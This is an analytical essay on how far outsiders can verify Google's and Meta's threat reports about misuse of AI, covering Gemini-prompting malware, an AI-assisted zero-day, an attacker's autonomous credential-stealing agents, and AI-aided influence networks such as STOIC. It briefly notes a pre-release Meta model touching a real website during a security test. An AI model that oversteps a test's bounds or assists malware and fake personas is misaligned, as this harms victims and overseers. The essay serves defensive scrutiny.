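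The report also introduced HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write a small C# program, which then downloads and runs another piece of malware. GTIG found many slightly different samples, all from a single VirusTotal submitter, and inferred that one person or a small group was testing a proof of concept. Researchers with access to VirusTotal's submission data could check this inference.

GTIG inferred the use of AI in COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency site, from technical evidence as well as writing style. The site's code used a component from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, and loaded images from Lovable's servers. Google also published some of the unusual log messages in the code, which others can use to recognise copies of the site.

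In another case, Google came closer to connecting use of Gemini with an attack. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and GTIG soon afterwards saw the group target all of those accounts with phishing emails. Most misuse reports lack such a link. Outsiders still have to trust Google for it, because a recipient could confirm the phishing email but not the earlier use of Gemini.

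Google wrote after almost every case that it had disabled the "assets" involved, but gave no numbers or dates. Its reports suggest that this had limited effect. APT42, an Iranian group, appears in the reports of January 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. Google announced in November that it had disabled the group's accounts, but its February report described more misuse by the group in the last quarter of 2025. The group may have opened new accounts or kept some that Google had missed. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that hackers can also get what they want before Google detects and disables their accounts.

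### A mix-up in the May 2026 report

The May report has long tables that match hackers' behaviour to MITRE's catalogues of techniques, but no list of indicators. The tables show defenders what kinds of behaviour to expect but don't help them find a particular file. Some details would be easy to check with a sample of the malware. For example, Google counted 32 places where the LONGSTREAM program checks the computer's daylight saving status, apparently to bury its malicious code in harmless activity.

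The report also seems to confuse two malware families.

| Report | PROMPTFLUX | HONESTCUE |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Asks Gemini for VBScript code to disguise and rewrite itself; rewriting switched off | Not covered |
| February 2026 | Uses a model to update itself | Asks Gemini for C# code for the next stage; does not rewrite itself |
| May 2026, main text | Experiments with using Gemini to generate code | Asks Gemini for VBScript code to disguise and rewrite itself |

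The May description of HONESTCUE closely follows the wording Google used for PROMPTFLUX in November. This is more likely an editing mistake than a sign that HONESTCUE changed, because Google mentions no new samples and a table in the same report still lists PROMPTFLUX as the family that modifies itself. Anyone who used the February indicators to obtain a HONESTCUE sample could settle the question by reading its code.

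The May report also describes PROMPTFLUX as malware that uses automated code modification to "bypass legacy security controls". It does not repeat that the malware's author had switched this function off, and it gives no evidence that anyone had since turned it on.

### Did AI find a zero-day?

In the May report, Google said that criminals had planned a large-scale attack using a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has fixed it. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, although they still needed a valid username and password. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and thought that it "may have prevented" the attack.

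Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to examine. It said it had high confidence, based on the attack script, that they had used some AI model to help find and exploit the flaw. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The score is better evidence of AI use than the emojis Microsoft found in OtterCookie, since an undisclosed flaw would not normally have an official score to copy.

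But this evidence is mainly about who wrote the script. A person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google bases its argument that AI also helped find the flaw on the flaw's type, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Language models are good at spotting such mistakes and traditional scanners tend to miss them, but human researchers find them too.

Google did not name the tool, and *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes it only as a widely used web administration tool. Nobody seems to have publicly identified it since. Withholding the name made sense while the tool's maker was preparing a fix. Once users have had time to install the fix, naming the tool would let researchers study the flaw and test whether the models of the time could find it.

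### The autumn 2026 reports

The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, draws on Mandiant's investigations, GTIG's tracking of hackers and detections on Google's platforms, according to CyberInsider. The best-known case came from Mandiant. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that an attacker, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. The agents searched for credentials, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without a human operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

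Mandiant's evidence may be stronger than a chatbot's logs, because an investigator working for the victim can examine the machines and the files left on them. But Mandiant belongs to Google, so its findings do not independently confirm GTIG's. It is also unclear what the six hours cover. SiliconANGLE applies the figure to stealing the credentials, while CyberInsider applies it to building and launching the operation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* applies it to planning, building and carrying out the operation. SiliconANGLE's account suggests that the original break-in happened before the six hours began.

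Mandiant's case also does not show how much AI helps a beginner, because the attacker could already break into a company's cloud systems. Townsend (2026) makes the broader claim in its headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. According to Expel, Hutchins acted as a novice and tried to get working malware from an AI model, but most of the malware he got failed.

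The case also appears in an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), adds no independent evidence. Its summary is AI-generated and repeats Google's account, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

On 16 November, Google released another edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. A companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026), promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to counter such attacks. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026), a news article, then used the post's slogan in its headline.

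The November report links to a separate Google post on ARTEX, the agent tool that Microsoft described in October and November. The two companies compete in AI and security, so it is useful for researchers to compare their accounts of the tool.

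## What can outsiders check in Meta's threat reports?

While Google's reports are largely about people who misused its Gemini models, Meta's are mostly about people who abused Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sometimes with other companies' AI tools. Meta's longest-running subject is what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), networks in which fake accounts are central to a covert attempt to manipulate public debate. Outsiders can check these cases more easily, because propagandists want the public to see their posts and anyone can save a copy. But Meta then removes the posts, which removes much of the evidence.

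### Does Meta report misuse of its own models?

Meta has started to report misuse of its own AI products. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in December, has a chapter on AI, but Meta said the chapter did not address policy violations involving its own AI products. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), dated August, does address them. Meta analysed about a month of prompts to its chatbot, Meta AI, that an automated classifier had flagged as risky. Nearly 92% of these prompts involved code for exploiting software flaws. Two kinds of remote-control malware each appeared in roughly 15%, while ransomware, social engineering and ways to avoid detection each appeared in fewer than 5%.

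Meta concluded that most of these users were still building their tools, and that AI was increasing the number of threat actors by lowering the skill they need. The percentages only weakly support these conclusions, because Meta did not disclose how many prompts or users they represent, how often the classifier was wrong, or how often the chatbot complied. The classifier may also explain some of the pattern, because a request for ransomware is easy to recognise, but a request for a phishing email can look like ordinary office work, as Meta had pointed out in December. Meta acknowledged that its observations depend on "where and how we look".

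The individual cases are more informative. One user repeatedly polished fake Meta security alerts, and another submitted hundreds of lines of working malware and asked for help understanding it. Several users could not manage basic technical tasks. This suggests that unskilled people are trying to use AI for hacking, but Meta does not show that any of them succeeded. The indicators it released with the report cover only influence operations, so outsiders have nothing to check these cases against.

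Meta described no misuse of its own AI agents, and said it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. In a separate post, it said that a pre-release model, Muse Spark 1.1, had interacted with a real website during a security test, and treated this as an accident.

Meta has also released models that anyone can download, including the Llama family. When someone runs Llama on their own computer, Meta receives no prompts, so it has no logs to search and no account to close. If they run it on a rented server, the hosting company may have records, but Meta doesn't. The figures for Meta AI therefore leave out all misuse of downloaded copies.

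### Fewer reports, and indicators on GitHub

Meta (2021) first published specific threat indicators for an influence operation in December of that year. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) for the first quarter, published in May, devoted an appendix to them. Meta announced a new format on its website in August 2025, and in December it switched from quarterly to twice-yearly reports, which it said would allow deeper analysis.

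| Report | Influence networks with account counts | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Use of AI, according to Meta | Where the indicators are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3 (China, Iran, Romania) | 872 | Probably some profile photos in the Chinese network | Appendix and GitHub |
| December 2025 | 7 | 402 | Broad use by an Indian network, for pictures, biographies, captions and comments | GitHub |
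| March 2026 | 6 | 1,345 | Wide use by a Pakistani network, some use by others | GitHub |
| August 2026 | 12 | 1,713 | Some use by every network | GitHub |

The account totals are sums of Meta's figures for each network. They leave out Pages, Groups and scams, which involve far larger numbers. In August 2026, for example, Meta reported removing more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. Outsiders can't verify any of these counts, and a higher count could mean more abuse or better detection.

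Anyone can open Meta's GitHub repository, *Threat Research Indicators*, while Google's collection is for registered users. But Meta shares scam signals privately with more than 95 partners.

In its May 2025 appendix, Meta listed 13 accounts and channels that the Romanian network used on X, YouTube and TikTok, but the "indicators" for its own platforms are just counts, such as "658 accounts". A researcher could look up what the network did on competitors' sites but not on Facebook. Privacy may be part of the reason, since some networks use accounts stolen from real people.

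Meta also said it removed all three of those networks before they could build "authentic audiences". But the Iranian network's Instagram accounts had about 63,000 followers, and the Romanian network had spent about $177,000 on ads. The followers may have been fake too, but Meta did not estimate how many were. Unlike a security vendor, Meta gains little from alarming readers and has good reason to stress that it caught a network early.

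Under the new schedule, outsiders also wait longer to learn about removals. A network that Meta removed in January 2026 would probably not have appeared in a report until August. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the March report as covering "the first part of 2026", but the influence networks in the March report were all removed in the last quarter of 2025.

### The Pakistani network

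Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) attributes one network to Inter-Services Public Relations, the Pakistani military's media wing. Its operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a Pakistani province, and praised the central government. Meta removed 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages, and the network spent around $3,000 on ads.

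Meta reported that the operators used AI to identify potential targets, write in English and Urdu, make lifelike videos of invented journalists, and develop and promote a website called The Balochistan Diaries. Some of the profile pictures were simply stolen from real people.

Meta did not explain how it recognised the AI content. It wrote that text on the website was "likely AI-assisted" and that some posts were "likely" AI-generated. It is harder to understand why Meta did not hedge its claim about targets, because a list of targets made with a chatbot would leave no obvious trace on Facebook. An AI company could find such a list in its logs. Meta began investigating after an unnamed "industry peer" shared information, so the claim may have come from an AI company, but this is a guess.

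Outsiders can check more of the network's public side. Meta named the website and one of the invented journalists, showed sample posts, and noted that the network was also on X and YouTube. Meta spelled the website's domain without the "o" in Balochistan, which may be a typing error, so it may help to search for both spellings. Outsiders could use these leads to confirm that the personas were fake, but probably not that the military ran them, and Meta published no evidence that it did.

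### Did every network use AI?

In August 2026, Meta made the much broader claim that every CIB network in its report had used some form of generative AI "that we could identify". It called this a meaningful shift from a year earlier.

The claim is easy to satisfy, since a single AI-generated profile photo would count, and Meta has been finding such photos since 2019. It is also hard to check against the report's case studies. Meta gave account counts for 12 networks, but its descriptions of four of them don't mention AI. One of these four ran Pages aimed at France and several African countries, and another used opinion surveys to influence people in Moldova. Meta may have found AI content in all four, but readers can't tell what it was.

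Meta described three trends. Some operators now combine AI-generated photos, videos and writing to build a single fake person. Others automate their work. For example, an Israeli commercial operation connected its fake accounts to an AI company's service to mass-produce comments. Video generation has also spread to networks linked to Russia and Iran and to firms that run influence campaigns for hire.

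The evidence for the second trend could be quite strong, because the AI company would have records of the requests, but Meta did not name the company. For video, Meta said that forensic analysis could still identify AI-generated footage "in most cases we reviewed", but it did not give the method, the number of cases or the error rate. AI-generated text is even harder to identify, because AI companies' labelling systems do not work on it, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Meta IDs networks pushing deceptive content likely generated by AI* pointed out in 2024.

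Outsiders know most about the example Meta chose for the first trend, the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI also exposed in August. Meta found its part of the network after OpenAI shared information, so the two reports are not independent. But Meta added facts that OpenAI could not get from its logs. The network had only about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, despite spending about $6,400 on ads, partly in Guatemalan quetzales. In another case, Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network targeting Africa, and OpenAI then investigated and removed the network's accounts from its service.

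Meta argues that it doesn't need to prove that a post came from AI, because it looks for fake identities, shared infrastructure and coordinated behaviour, which expose a network however polished its content is. This is a sensible way to enforce rules, and it means that mistakes about whether a post came from AI do less harm. But it is a poor way to measure how common AI use is. Meta's conclusion that its defences "remain effective" also rests on the networks it caught, and its report would not include a network that used AI well enough to escape notice.

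### STOIC, seen from three sides

In the STOIC case of 2024, a research group, a social media company and an AI company all examined the same network. That February, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) described suspicious X accounts spreading accusations against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. According to CyberScoop, the researcher Marc Owen Jones had also flagged the campaign. In March, DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) covered accounts promoting a supposed nonprofit, United Citizens for Canada.

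Meta named the organiser on 29 May, when its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) linked the network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI did the same a day later in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and gave the details in a case study, *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024).

| | DFRLab | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
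| What it could see | Public posts | Facebook and Instagram accounts and their technical data | Prompts and outputs |
| Size of the network | At least 50 accounts on Facebook, 18 on Instagram and over 100 on X | 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group | A "cluster" of accounts |
| Use of AI | Profile pictures | Comments, "likely" | Articles, comments and invented personas |
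| Topics | UNRWA, Muslims in Canada | The Gaza war, UNRWA, US campuses, Muslims in Canada | The same, plus Qatar, an Israeli trade union federation and India's election |

Meta's and OpenAI's reports on STOIC were only partly independent, although NBC Los Angeles called them independent. Meta began its investigation after reading DFRLab's research, and OpenAI used the same research to trace where its models' output had appeared, though it described the operation as previously unreported. Neither company credited the other with identifying STOIC, and each had its own records to go on. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than the joint report of February 2024, for which Microsoft gave OpenAI the leads. But neither company explained what tied the accounts to STOIC. They also published a day apart and listed the same four web domains, so they may well have shared information.

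The cross-check was most useful for checking whether AI was used. Meta could only judge that some comments were probably AI-generated, but OpenAI had its models' outputs and showed examples that had appeared as comments on Instagram. This supports Meta's judgement in general, although neither company published enough for readers to match individual comments.

Outsiders had less success checking who paid for the campaign. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, carried a story saying the *New York Times* and *Haaretz* had reported that Israel's government commissioned and paid for STOIC's work. Israel denied a link, according to Darpan Magazine's *Israel denies link to Islamophobic campaign in Canada*. In the Toronto Star's *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign*, Canada's foreign ministry said it had corroborated "elements" of the allegations but could not "decisively attribute" the campaign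 to a state. Meta and OpenAI named STOIC as the contractor but did not name a client, and their records may not have shown one.

### Access to removed posts

OpenAI cautioned that its figures for STOIC's audience might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts. Meta's solution is the Influence Operations Research Archive, which gives vetted researchers access to posts that were public before Meta removed them. A university team with access could examine the Pakistani network's comments. Journalists without access and the general public have to rely on Meta's screenshots or on copies somebody saved before the posts were removed. The archive can't settle attribution, which often depends on private data such as login records.

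Meta has worked with outside analysts on removed accounts before. Its *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) covers a network run from the United States, with 39 Facebook and 26 Instagram accounts, and links to a study of it by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a social media analysis company. The researchers could study the posts in detail, but they depended on Meta and Twitter for the data.

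It has become harder for some outsiders to find a network before Meta removes it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and many journalists used to search public posts and see which were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, including comments. But applicants generally have to pass a review and belong to an academic or nonprofit research institution, which excludes most commercial newsrooms. Neither tool has been a permanent record of removed posts.

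In the May 2024 report, Meta credited public research by nonprofit groups in three of its six new cases. The groups included DFRLab and the campaign group Gong, which had exposed a Croatian network. In August 2026, Meta credited such a group in only one of 12 cases, for spotting a fake research institute in Moldova. There are too few cases to conclude that closing CrowdTangle caused the drop, and Meta may have become better at finding networks itself.

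In January 2020, Suiche and Basel complained in *Facebook's Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* that much of the information companies shared about networks engaged in such behavior was incomplete or missing. Meta has since added public indicators and the archive, which address much of that complaint. It has also become more candid about the limits of takedowns, writing in August 2026 that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign Meta has been removing since 2022, went quiet in late January 2026 and returned in March, this time targeting Hungary's election.
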